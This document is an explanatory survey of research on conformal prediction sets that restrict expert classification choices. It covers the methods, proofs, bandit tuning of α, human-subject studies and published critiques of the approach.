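# Improving expert predictions with conformal prediction sets: the work of Eleni Straitouri, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues

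## How the system narrows an expert's choices

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2023), a machine learning paper by Eleni Straitouri, Lequn Wang, Nastaran Okati and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, proposes a computer system to help people with classification tasks, in which they must pick one label from a fixed list. Examples include a doctor naming the lung condition on an X-ray and a person sorting photographs by what they show. Most systems built for this purpose suggest a single answer, which the expert can accept or reject. This system shows a short list of possible answers, called the prediction set, and the expert must choose from it. The researchers presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. Wang was at Cornell University, and the other three were at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. An earlier version,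 *Provably Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, appeared in 2022.

### The problem of misplaced trust

An expert who sees a single suggested answer has to decide whether to believe it. The average accuracy of the classifier (the trained program that makes the suggestion) is a poor guide, because accuracy varies greatly from case to case. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm to grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its error rate was about 4%, against 5.5% for doctors, but it made no errors on roughly 40% of the images and far more than its average on a small group of others. The researchers proposed triage, in which the algorithm handles some images alone and doctors handle the rest, and this lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Straitouri and her co-authors wanted a human to decide every case,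 so they could not divide the work this way.

People are bad at spotting when a classifier is wrong. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, asked 175 adults to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to say which of two crowds was larger. Participants followed wrong recommendations even on tasks they mostly got right unaided, and when they had information showing that the system's confidence was low. Telling them more about the system's training data, design and performance made them follow its recommendations more often, whether right or wrong.

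Confidence scores did somewhat better in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). Participants guessed from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and those who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was higher. But their decisions did not become more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better-placed trust improves accuracy only if the human knows something that makes up for the model's errors. Explanations of individual predictions had no clear effect even on trust.

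Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same pattern in a much larger sample. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, they pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI help did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, but it did matter whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments, people sorting bird images scored 81% alone and 90% with a classifier that scored 73%. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with help, still below the classifier's 73%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are worse than the machine at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

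Studies from 2026 also found mixed results. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, fixed the AI's accuracy at 60% and varied the information shown with its answers. On visual puzzles, neither explanations nor probabilities helped significantly more than the answer alone. On questions from the American law school admission test, explanations written by a language model raised participants' accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, while probabilities had no effect. The improvement was large, but the groups had only 20 people each, and even participants who saw the explanations corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with a system that assessed the photographs and the specifications separately. People followed the advice more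 when they saw the two assessments agree, although the experimenters had made agreement unrelated to whether the advice was right, and seeing them disagree had no effect.

Extra information sometimes helps a good deal, but nobody can yet predict when it will. Gomez Rodriguez saw this as a reason to offer a different kind of help. He described it in a 2023 keynote, *Improving Decision Making with Machine Learning, Provably*, at HLDM'23, a workshop on joint human and machine decisions whose *Call for Papers* (2023) lists him as a speaker. He contrasted existing systems, which always try to solve the classification task, with one that "simplifies, rather than solves". His running example was a photograph that might show a truck, a pick-up or a car. The usual system picks one of them, while his removes the labels that look implausible and lets the person choose among the rest. The paper argues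 that this suits how people already decide, since experts facing many alternatives tend to narrow them to a few before choosing.

### From classifier scores to a prediction set

The system can use any off-the-shelf classifier that gives each label a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for likelier labels. The hard part is deciding how high a label must score to make the list. Straitouri and colleagues fix how often the list should contain the right answer and let its length vary. Fixing the length, such as by always listing the top three labels, would be simplest, but they point out that it is then hard to say how often the list will contain the right answer without making assumptions about the data and the classifier.

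The system does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the classifier's performance on cases with known answers. These m cases form the calibration set. For each one, the system computes a conformal score, which is one minus the classifier's score for the true label. A low conformal score means the classifier gave the true label a high score, and a conformal score near 1 means the classifier was badly wrong.

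The designer then picks α, the rate at which the true label may be missing from the list. The system sorts the m conformal scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the system scores every label in the same way, and the labels whose scores are at or below the threshold make up the prediction set.

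With a calibration set of nine cases and α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth smallest of the nine scores, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. In this example, that score is 0.70. For a new photograph, the classifier gives truck 0.45, pick-up 0.35 and car 0.15, with the remaining 0.05 spread over other labels. The conformal scores are 0.55 for truck, 0.65 for pick-up and 0.85 for car. Only truck and pick-up fall below 0.70, so the expert sees {truck, pick-up}.

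The probability that the set contains the true label, called its coverage, is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(m+1). For example, nine calibration cases and one new case give ten true-label scores. If all ten cases come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from first to tenth, so it is at or below the eighth smallest calibration score eight times in ten. This argument holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier produces high conformal scores on the calibration set, which raise the threshold and lead to long lists that rule out little. In the abstract of an earlier talk, published by the Cambridge ELLIS Unit (2023), Gomez Rodriguez wrote that the system is robust to an inaccurate classifier, but that the effort it saves the expert depends on the classifier's accuracy.

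Lowering α can add labels to the set but never removes any. Suppose the sixth smallest calibration score is 0.60 and the largest is 0.88. With α = 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.60 and the set for the photograph contains only truck. With α = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.88 and the set contains car as well as the other two labels.

The list can be empty when the classifier spreads its scores across many labels. At a threshold of 0.70, a label needs a classifier score of at least 0.30, and a very confusing image may have no label that scores this high. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) point out in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* that an empty set cannot contain the true label, so the system can let the expert choose from all the labels.

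### Why the expert has to choose from the list

An expert with a list in hand could be right in two ways. The truth is on the list and the expert picks it, or the truth is missing and the expert names it anyway. The system rules out the second by accepting only answers from the list. What remains is a product:

success probability = coverage × success probability when the true label is in the set

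Both factors depend on α. A larger α makes the lists shorter and easier to choose from, but they omit the correct answer more often. With coverage of 0.80, the system helps an expert who is right 70% of the time unaided only if the expert chooses correctly in more than 87.5% of the cases where the correct answer is on the list, since 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. With coverage of 0.95, this threshold falls to about 74%, but the lists are longer. Coverage also limits the accuracy an expert can reach with the system, so an expert who is right 90% of the time alone will do worse with coverage of 0.80, however short and clear the lists are.

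Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call a system strict if the expert must choose from the list, and lenient if the expert can overrule it. Under a lenient system, the expert can still be right when the list omits the correct answer, but again needs a sense of when the list is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) call this the key rationale for restricting the expert's agency. Straitouri and colleagues (2023) knew the objection from a 2021 study by Levy and colleagues, who had noted that people who receive a list of suggestions still have to judge when to trust it. A strict system removes that judgment, and the designer can then use α alone to set the balance between misleading lists and hard choices.

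The abstract of Gomez Rodriguez's CiTIUS lecture, *Improving Decision Making with Machine Learning, Provably*, presents limiting experts' agency as a source of better performance. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes the principle as "adaptively controlling the level of human agency". Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare the system to the automation in aircraft that stops pilots from taking certain actions. The comparison is fair in that experts in other fields do accept such limits, but this system by design blocks the correct answer in a share α of cases, including some that the expert would have got right alone.

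In a footnote, Straitouri and colleagues say that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. This is in slight tension with their main argument, because an expert who switches it off has to judge when not to trust it, and the design was supposed to make that skill unnecessary. If experts switch it off as rarely as the wording suggests, average accuracy should barely change.

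### How the search picks α

The formula shows that some value of α is best, but not which one. α could be any number between 0 and 1, but the threshold is always one of the m calibration scores, so there are only m different systems to compare. With nine calibration cases, for example, α = 0.10 and α = 0.15 both select the ninth smallest score and produce identical lists. The search can therefore estimate how accurate the expert would be with every threshold and keep the one with the highest estimate.

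The estimate needs a set of cases with known labels, separate from the calibration set. For each case, the program builds the list for a given threshold. The case's score is the probability that the expert would pick the true label from that list, or zero if the label is missing. The average score over all cases is the estimated success probability.

No expert has yet used the system, so Straitouri and colleagues estimate the probability from a confusion matrix, a table of how often unaided experts give each label for each true label. They combine it with a standard model of choice, the multinomial logit, which assigns each option a weight and makes the chance of choosing it proportional to the exponential of that weight. They set the weights to the logarithms of the entries in the confusion matrix. The exponentials and logarithms cancel, so the probability of a right answer is how often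 unaided experts give that answer, divided by how often they give any of the answers still on the list.

Suppose that experts who see a photograph of a truck and can choose any label say truck 60% of the time, pick-up 25%, car 10% and something else 5%. The model then predicts the following for such photographs.

| List shown | Calculation | Predicted share correct |
|---|---|---|
| {truck} | 0.60 / 0.60 | 1.00 |
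| {truck, pick-up} | 0.60 / 0.85 | 0.71 |
| {truck, pick-up, car} | 0.60 / 0.95 | 0.63 |
| All labels | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Any list without truck | none | 0 |

Two photographs of trucks illustrate the search. The first is the one from before. For the second, the classifier wrongly ranks pick-up first, with 0.60 for pick-up, 0.20 for truck and 0.15 for car. At a threshold of 0.60, the lists are {truck} and {pick-up}, which count as 1 and 0, for an average of 0.50. At 0.70, the first list grows to {truck, pick-up} while the second still lacks truck, and the average falls to 0.35. At 0.88, both lists contain truck, pick-up and car, and the average rises to 0.63. Of these three thresholds, the search would keep 0.88. Because the estimate can fall and then rise again as the lists grow, the program checks every threshold instead of stopping at the first peak.

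The method needs only a record of unaided answers from the experts, but it relies on the rescaling. The model assumes that experts choose truck over pick-up in a ratio of 60 to 25 whatever else is on the list. This assumption is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the authors cite experiments in which people's choices violate it.

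## What was proved, and on which assumptions

### A condition for improvement

When Straitouri and colleagues posted their preprint in January 2022, its title began with the word "Provably". Its Proposition 1 concerns a system with a fixed α and follows almost directly from the product formula for the success probability. Coverage is at least 1 − α, so the expert does better with the system than alone if

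(1 − α) × success probability when the true label is in the set > success probability alone

This is a condition that a system has to meet, and some systems fail it. Take an expert who is right 76% of the time unaided. With α = 0.05, and an expert who picks the right label from 85% of the lists that contain it, the left side is 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81 and the system helps. With α = 0.15 the lists are shorter, and the expert might now choose correctly from 88% of those that contain the truth. But 0.85 × 0.88 = 0.75, so this expert would do better alone. (Actual coverage can be a little higher than 1 − α, but with 1,200 calibration cases the excess is under a tenth of a percentage point, too small to rescue the system.)

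The 85% and 88% figures are unknown until experts have used the system. Proposition 1 doesn't give them, so the designer has to measure them or predict them from a model of the expert.

The version published in 2023 contains a proof about the search for α and a warning about the coverage guarantee. Its title does not include the word "Provably", but Gomez Rodriguez kept the word in the title of his keynote that year. One slide from the keynote describes a system meant to simplify the task "as much as possible, provably".

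### Why tuning α weakens the coverage guarantee

The standard guarantee holds only if α is independent of the calibration data. A designer who tunes α on those data violates this condition.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. With nine calibration cases and α fixed at 0.2 beforehand, coverage averages at least 0.80, but it varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. A designer who first looks at the results and then chooses a setting with short lists will tend to pick a threshold that is too low by chance, so the lists will omit the true label more often than α suggests. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) likens this to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until something looks significant.

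Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore rely on a different guarantee in their later paper, one that applies to the particular calibration set used. If that set has enough cases, coverage lies within a chosen margin of 1 − α with a chosen high probability. At α = 0.1 and 1,200 calibration cases, the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.9 percentage points, so the margin can be small.

Other researchers have worked on the general problem. The method in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) puts a band around the whole distribution of conformal scores, so the guarantee covers every α and the designer can choose one after seeing the data. The guarantee is looser as a result. With 1,200 cases, the classical band, which comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives a 90% chance that coverage is within about four percentage points of its nominal value for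 every α at once.

Straitouri and colleagues fixed coverage and let the length of the list vary. In *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025), the designer instead sets a rule for the length, lets the error rate α vary from case to case, and estimates the average miss rate from the calibration data. The method uses e-values, a measure of statistical evidence that remains valid when the analyst picks the error rate after seeing the data.

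### How close the search comes to the best α

The paper's main result on accuracy does not use conformal coverage, so losing the standard guarantee does not affect it. The search scores a list at zero when the true label is missing, so its accuracy estimates already count the misses. The same proof would work for any m rules for making lists, conformal or not.

That result is Proposition 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the α that the search chooses gives a success probability within 2ε of the best among the m candidates, where

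ε = √( ln(m/δ) / (2m) )

Here δ is the highest probability of the bound failing that the designer will accept. The m inside the logarithm is the number of thresholds compared, and the m in the denominator is the number of cases used for each estimate.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. For a single threshold, the chance that the estimate misses by more than ε in a given direction is at most e^(−2mε²), which for this ε equals δ/m. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the chance of such a miss at any of the m thresholds is at most δ. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the threshold with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Strictly, allowing for errors in both directions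 at every threshold puts 2m/δ inside the logarithm instead of m/δ, which changes the result very little.

With m = 1,200 and δ = 0.1, ε is about 0.063, and the guaranteed gap is about 12.5 percentage points. If an expert would reach 84% with the best threshold, the proposition allows the search to pick one that brings only 71.5%. An expert who is right 76% of the time alone would then be worse off. The bound tightens slowly as the data grow:

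| m | ε | Guaranteed gap from the best α |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.172 | 34 points |
| 1,200 | 0.063 | 12.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 4.8 points |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 1.7 points |

Real losses are probably much smaller than the bound. The bound has to hold for every possible classifier and expert, and the union bound adds up the risks of all m thresholds as if each failed separately. Neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same lists, so their estimates mostly go wrong together.

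Straitouri and colleagues prove only asymptotically, as the size m of the calibration set grows without limit, that an expert does no worse with the system than alone. For a calibration set of ordinary size, the proof does not rule out that the system lowers the expert's accuracy. The loosest threshold, which is the largest calibration score, leaves out the true label in at most one case in m + 1 on average. Under the paper's model of the expert, a list that contains the true label never lowers accuracy, so this threshold can lower the expert's accuracy by at most 1/(m + 1). As m grows, both this bound and ε shrink to zero, so the search finds a threshold with which the expert does at least as well as alone.

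"Best" here also means best among the m conformal thresholds. De Toni and colleagues later proved that conformal sets are in general not the most helpful sets to show experts.

### What the proof takes for granted

All of this assumes that the cases come independently from one fixed distribution. A hospital that calibrates the system on images from one scanner has no guarantee about coverage or accuracy on images from a different scanner.

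The calibration labels also have to be correct. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez cite work that found conformal prediction robust to label noise, which is some reassurance about coverage. But the 2023 search also uses the labels to estimate accuracy, and wrong labels can lead it to choose the wrong threshold.

The proof also treats the confusion matrix as known. With 16 labels, the matrix has 256 entries to estimate from a limited number of human answers, and the margin ε does not account for errors in those estimates.

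The matrix has a further limitation, which more data would not fix. It has one row for each true label, so the model makes no distinction between photographs of trucks. Suppose half of them are clear and unaided experts get 90% of those right, while the other half are blurred and experts get 30% right. The matrix records only the average, 60%. Suppose also that the clear photographs are easier for the classifier, and the system shows {truck} for those and {truck, pick-up, car} for the blurred ones, with only 5% of unaided answers falling outside the longer list. The model predicts accuracies of 100% and 63%, for an average of 82%. But rescaling the answers to the blurred photographs alone gives 0.30/0.95, or about 32%, so the true average is 66%. The system still improves accuracy, but by 6 points instead of the predicted 22.

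Later work set out to remove the assumption of a multinomial logit model, with its independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the earlier truck example, the list {truck, pick-up} rules out 15% of the unaided answers. The model divides these between truck and pick-up in the ratio 60 to 25, so predicted accuracy rises from 60% to 71%.

But the people who would have said car may well have seen a smallish vehicle, and with car off the list, pick-up is the closest remaining label. If that whole 15% moves to pick-up, the split becomes 60 to 40 and accuracy stays at 60%. If such lists contain the true label only 90% of the time, the expert's overall accuracy is 54%, lower than without the list, while the model predicts 64%. If everyone moved to truck instead, accuracy on lists containing truck would be 75%, so the model can also underestimate accuracy. Straitouri and colleagues also simulated experts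 who violate the assumption.

### A weaker assumption about experts

In both versions of the truck example, everyone who would say truck from the full list still says truck from the short one. The versions differ only in what the other people choose. In their follow-up paper, whose final version appeared in 2024, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume roughly what the two versions share and drop the rest of the expert model, so they need neither a confusion matrix nor a formula for how people choose.

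Straitouri, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues define two forms of monotonicity. Under interventional monotonicity, experts are on average at least as likely to answer a given case correctly with a smaller prediction set as with a larger one, provided the smaller set lies within the larger and contains the true label. Counterfactual monotonicity applies to each individual answer. If an expert picked the true label from the larger set, the same expert would have picked it from the smaller one, with everything else the same. It follows that an expert who failed with the smaller set would also have failed with the larger. In Gomez Rodriguez's keynote example, someone who chooses truck from a longer list would also have chosen it from {truck, pick-up}.

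The case for both comes from psychology and marketing studies suggesting that choosing gets harder as the number of options grows. Exceptions are easy to imagine. For example, a person might choose truck as the middle option between bus and pick-up, then switch to pick-up once bus is removed.

Experimenters can test the interventional form by showing different lists to different people. In the researchers' own study, it held as long as the images were not too easy, and *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) confirmed this with a further analysis of the same data. No experiment can establish the counterfactual form, because nobody can judge the same photograph for the first time with two different lists. Suppose 60 of 100 people are right with a long list, and 70 of another 100 are right with a short one. The short list may have helped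 ten people and hurt none, or helped fifteen and hurt five. The averages would be the same, but the second case would violate counterfactual monotonicity. Since the counterfactual form implies the interventional one, an experiment can still refute the counterfactual form by showing that the interventional form fails.

Both forms also assume that α affects the expert only through the list shown. Under this assumption, an expert who has learned over a hundred cases that the lists are often wrong would choose from the next one exactly as a newcomer would. That may be reasonable for a short online task, but it is harder to believe of a radiologist who uses the system every day.

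### Learning α from the experts' answers

Without a model to predict how experts would do, the program has to test different values of α on them. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each value of α corresponds to a machine, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Regret is the expected number of right answers lost because the program did not use the best α from the start.

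A standard method, successive elimination, tries every remaining α once, updates the average for each, and drops any whose plausible range lies wholly below another's. It then repeats this with the rest. A pass over 1,200 candidates takes 1,200 expert answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's variant, counterfactual successive elimination, needs far fewer because one answer gives the result for many values of α.

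With nine calibration cases the candidates are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The program starts with the median, 0.5, and shows an expert the list for a photograph of a truck. Larger values of α would have given the same list or a shorter one, and smaller values the same or a longer one. What the program can infer depends on the answer:

- If the expert picks truck, then every α above 0.5 would also have led to a right answer wherever its list still contains truck, by counterfactual monotonicity. Where truck is missing, the answer would have been wrong, because the system is strict.
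- If truck is on the list and the expert picks something else, then every α below 0.5 would also have led to a wrong answer, again by monotonicity.
- If truck is not on the list, every α above 0.5 would have failed too. This needs no assumption about people, since the shorter lists cannot contain truck either.

Whichever happens, the program now has a result for at least five of the nine values. It takes the median of the values without a result, shows the corresponding list for a new case, and repeats this until every α has a result. This takes at most four answers in total instead of nine, and for 1,200 candidates at most 11 instead of 1,200. The program compares the averages and eliminates the weak values only after every α has a result.

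For ordinary successive elimination with m candidates, expected regret after t cases grows no faster than √(mt log T), where T is the total number of cases planned. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez prove a bound of √(t log m log T) for their version. They call this an exponential improvement because log m replaces m. For 1,200 candidates, the new bound is about 13 times smaller, ignoring constants. Under both bounds, the average regret per case shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate.

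However, the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as if the results recorded for each α were an unbiased sample, and the way the program collects them biases some of them. Suppose three values of α give lists that always contain the true label, and experts are right 60% of the time with the median list and 80% with the shortest. When an expert succeeds with the median list, the program also records a success for the shortest list. When an expert fails, it records nothing for the shortest list and tries that list on a new case, where the expert is right 80% of the time. The recorded success rate for the shortest list is therefore 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.92, above its true rate of 0.80. More data will not remove this bias, which could lead the program to discard the best α. The published proof does not account for it, so the regret bound is in doubt, although the algorithm performed well on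 the answers of real participants.

The authors also adapted UCB1, another standard bandit method, which always tries the α with the highest plausible accuracy. They give no regret bound for this version, because they cannot say in advance how many results they will be able to infer from each answer.

Even a sound bound would compare the program with the best α, not with the unaided expert, and experts have to answer real cases with poor lists while the program is still learning. The program also needs the true label after each answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that in some settings this is possible only while designers are building the system, and they leave the guarantees for that case to future work.

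## Tests with simulated experts and with people

In 2023 Straitouri and colleagues used simulated experts to estimate how much accuracy the system adds in practice, which the proofs do not show. People first chose from its lists in the follow-up study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez.

### Simulated experts

The simplest simulations used artificial tasks with ten labels. Straitouri and colleagues varied the accuracy of the expert and the classifier. A program picked labels from the lists as their model predicts an expert would.

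| Expert alone | Classifier alone | Expert with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 68% |
| 90% | 30% | 90% |
| 30% | 90% | 91% |

An expert and a classifier that were each right half the time reached 68% accuracy together. When one was much better than the other, their accuracy together was about what the better one achieved alone. A classifier that is wrong 70% of the time could easily make a good expert less accurate, but the search can guard against this by choosing long lists. With a weak expert and a strong classifier, nearly all the accuracy comes from the classifier.

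For a more realistic test, the researchers used CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories that people had already labelled without help. Those people were right 94.7% of the time, and the classifiers alone were right 92.8% to 96.4% of the time. The simulated expert, choosing from the system's lists, was right 98.7% to 99.0% of the time, depending on the classifier. On these figures, the system removes at least three quarters of the errors that people make alone. With lists of a fixed length, the simulated expert scored between 96.7% and 98.0%. The system probably does better because a list that always has two labels makes the expert choose between them even when the classifier is almost certain.

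However, only the unaided answers came from people. As Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez later acknowledged, the 2023 paper used the same model of the expert to find α and evaluate the result, so these simulations could not test whether people choose as the model predicts. The model may well overestimate how accurate people would be with prediction sets, because it doesn't account for how clear each photograph is, and people who are right 94.7% of the time probably make most of their mistakes on a few unclear photographs.

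Straitouri and colleagues tested one way their model of expert choice could be wrong. They simulated experts who violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that removing a label changes the relative odds of those that remain. This lowered accuracy, but only slightly when the classifier was accurate, because an accurate classifier produces many lists with only one label. The expert has no choice to make on those lists, so a wrong model of choice has no effect there. If 90% of the lists have one label and the violation lowers accuracy on the others by ten points, overall accuracy falls by only one point. The test is less reassuring about harder tasks, where most lists have several labels and the expert's judgment matters more.

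### What happened when people used the system

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and collected 194,407 answers. The participants sorted 1,200 photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, oven, elephant and bird. The photographs had added visual noise. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier, a neural network from the mid-2010s called VGG-19, was right 84.8% of the time.

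The researchers set aside 120 photographs for calibration. They worked out every list that the system could produce for each photograph and collected about ten answers per list on average. To find the accuracy for a given α, they looked up the answers to the lists that this α produces, so they could compare every α on the same photographs. But the method cannot capture how people would behave after long experience with one α. Someone who has learned that the lists are almost always right might trust them more. This limitation matters most when people are free to overrule the lists.

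The researchers tested a strict version of the system and a lenient one, which added an "Other" option to the labels on the list. The strict version was more accurate at every α with competitive results. At high values of α, both versions approach the accuracy of people working alone, because many lists are empty and both versions then let people choose from all 16 labels. The paper plots the two accuracy curves, but its text does not give the size of the gap or the strict version's best accuracy.

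With the lenient version, participants sometimes found the right label when it was not on the list, but more often they gave a wrong answer when it was. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez give this as the reason the strict version did better. The count does not isolate the harm done by leniency, because some of the wrong answers were labels on the list, which participants could also have picked under the strict version. The strict version's higher overall accuracy does not depend on this count, though, and it supports the argument for restricting people's choices.

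It is less clear how far that result extends, because the classifier in this study was more accurate than the participants. A strict system that showed only the classifier's first choice would have scored 84.8%, almost nine points above people alone. Some of the benefit of restricting people may therefore come from letting the classifier decide more often. The study did not include a classifier less accurate than the participants, and restriction would probably help less in that case. Restriction did not improve accuracy in the simulation with a 90% accurate expert and a 30% accurate classifier.

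The researchers also used the participants' answers to test the 2023 search on real choices for the first time. It found a worse α than the newer bandit methods, which is some evidence that the multinomial logit model mispredicts people, as its critics would expect. The comparison somewhat favours the newer methods, since they learned from the same photographs on which the researchers then measured accuracy. The result also does not mean that people were less accurate with the older search than on their own.

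To see how quickly the bandit methods learn, the researchers ran them on the recorded answers, 1,080 at a time. The versions that assume monotonicity lost fewer right answers while learning than the standard versions did. They also did better than versions that infer only what is certain without that assumption. The adapted UCB1 did best.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then broke monotonicity by shuffling right and wrong answers among the lists for the same photograph. Even when they did this for every photograph, the adapted UCB1 found an α that was only 3.8% less accurate than the best one. The method can evidently tolerate large violations of the assumption, at least on this task.

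They also tested the assumption that people do better with shorter lists. They divided the photographs into five equal groups by difficulty and considered only lists that contained the true label. In the three hardest groups, accuracy was higher with shorter lists. In the two easiest groups, people were almost always right whatever the length. The assumption applies to each photograph, but ten or so answers per list were too few to test photographs individually. The comparison may also be biased, because a short list contains the true label only if the classifier ranks that label highly, and photographs that are easy for the classifier may also be easy for people. Grouping by difficulty reduces this problem but may not remove it.

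Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that they tested only one task, on one collection of everyday images, with no domain experts. They call for studies with people such as doctors but note that these would be expensive. Their own study cost £7,150 even without specialists. Its participants saw nothing that the classifier lacked, whereas a doctor reading a scan may know things about the patient that the classifier does not. It is hard to tell from this study how much a restriction would hinder someone with such knowledge.

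### Lists that people were free to ignore

Three other teams have given people conformal lists as advice, leaving them free to choose any label. The researchers did not tune α to maximise people's accuracy. These studies therefore provide evidence on whether a list is useful, but not on whether forcing people to choose from it is better.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) report the largest benefit, in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They ran a randomised trial with 450 people and published their plan for the main analysis in advance. Some participants identified objects photographed from odd angles, after seeing each image for 0.22 seconds. Others named the emotion in Reddit comments, or said what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Each participant got no help, the classifier's top three labels, or a conformal list. The researchers set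 α to match how often the three-label lists left out the correct label, which was between 2% and 9% depending on the task.

People with conformal lists were more accurate than people without help on all three tasks, and more accurate than people with three-label lists. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with three-label lists. The conformal lists helped most when they had only one label. Cresswell and colleagues also tried a less efficient way of building the lists for the emotion task, which raised the average length from 2.49 labels to 2.77. Accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer lists had a single label. This fits the assumption that shorter lists make the task easier. The lists did not reliably save time, and people without help were the fastest on the emotion task.

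Participants knew the stated coverage of the conformal lists and picked a label outside them about as often as the lists were supposed to be wrong: in 5% of cases on the object task, 8% on the emotion task and 1% on the name task. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that lists of varying length may help people see when to trust them. But the matching rates do not show that people chose outside the lists when the lists were wrong, since someone who ignored 8% of the lists at random would produce the same figure on the emotion task.

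These numbers also imply that requiring people to choose from the same lists could have raised accuracy by at most eight points on the emotion task and one point on the name task, if it changed only the answers outside the lists. A different α might have raised it more. On the emotion task the classifier alone was right 67.2% of the time, so requiring people to accept its first choice would have made them eight points more accurate than they were with advisory lists. The classifier also did better than people with lists on the name task, but not on the object task. It was poor at recognising some objects, such as bandages and batteries, and its lists tended to make people worse at recognising them.

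Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found much less benefit. Their participants labelled 16 images each, either alone or with one of three displays: the classifier's top label with its probability, its top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal list with 95% coverage. Some images resembled the classifier's training images, and others had one of five kinds of artificial corruption.

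Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist whose lab ran the study, described the results on a statistics blog. On familiar images, conformal lists helped little more than the other displays and lowered accuracy for some kinds of image. On corrupted images, people with conformal lists did slightly better. The lists had an advantage there because they contained the true label for 95% of the corrupted test images, compared with 83% for the top ten labels and 70% for the top label alone.

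The lists in this study were far longer than those in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, where the averages were between 1.7 and 2.5 labels. On familiar images, they averaged about 11 labels for easy images and 30 for hard ones. On hard corrupted images, the average was about 61, and some participants saw more than a hundred labels. The rival displays also differed, because participants in Hullman's lab saw probabilities beside the top labels, which Cresswell and colleagues deliberately withheld. Either difference could explain why one team found a clear benefit and the other did not. The long lists also show why the choice of α matters, since searching for the value that made people most accurate might have led to lists that were short enough to use but omitted the correct label more often.

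*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022), by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, is the earliest of the three studies. They compared lists at a fixed coverage with the classifier's top label alone and found that people did better with the lists. They also proposed leaving some cases entirely to the human, which shortens the lists for the rest. But Cresswell and colleagues point out that the experimenters picked the images by hand to highlight cases where the top label was wrong or where the shortened lists had an advantage. This selection breaks the coverage guarantee and makes the top label look worse than it would in ordinary use.

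### Criticism of the evidence and of the lists themselves

Cresswell and colleagues object that the 2023 paper assumes people can make good use of prediction sets and supports this only with algorithmic "experts", which is a fair description of the simulations. They also say that the follow-up compared only people who had to choose from the prediction set with people who did not have to. This is less fair to the follow-up's final version, which also reports the 76.0% accuracy of people who had all 16 labels to choose from. Neither the simulations nor the follow-up tested whether people would do as well with the classifier's single best answer, the kind of help the system is meant to replace.

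Other objections concern the coverage guarantee. Hullman responded in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* to the computer scientist Ben Recht, who had argued that the guarantee is often of little use because it holds only on average. A doctor wants to know how likely the list is to be right for this patient, and no method can guarantee that without further assumptions about the data. Recht also argued that uncertainty matters less when people can correct a bad decision later. Hullman agreed with many of these criticisms but thought that a list could still be useful, for example if it reminded a hurried doctor of a condition they had overlooked. It could also distract the doctor with conditions that don't apply. She doubted that the guarantee would make the list much more useful than a simpler list of likely labels.

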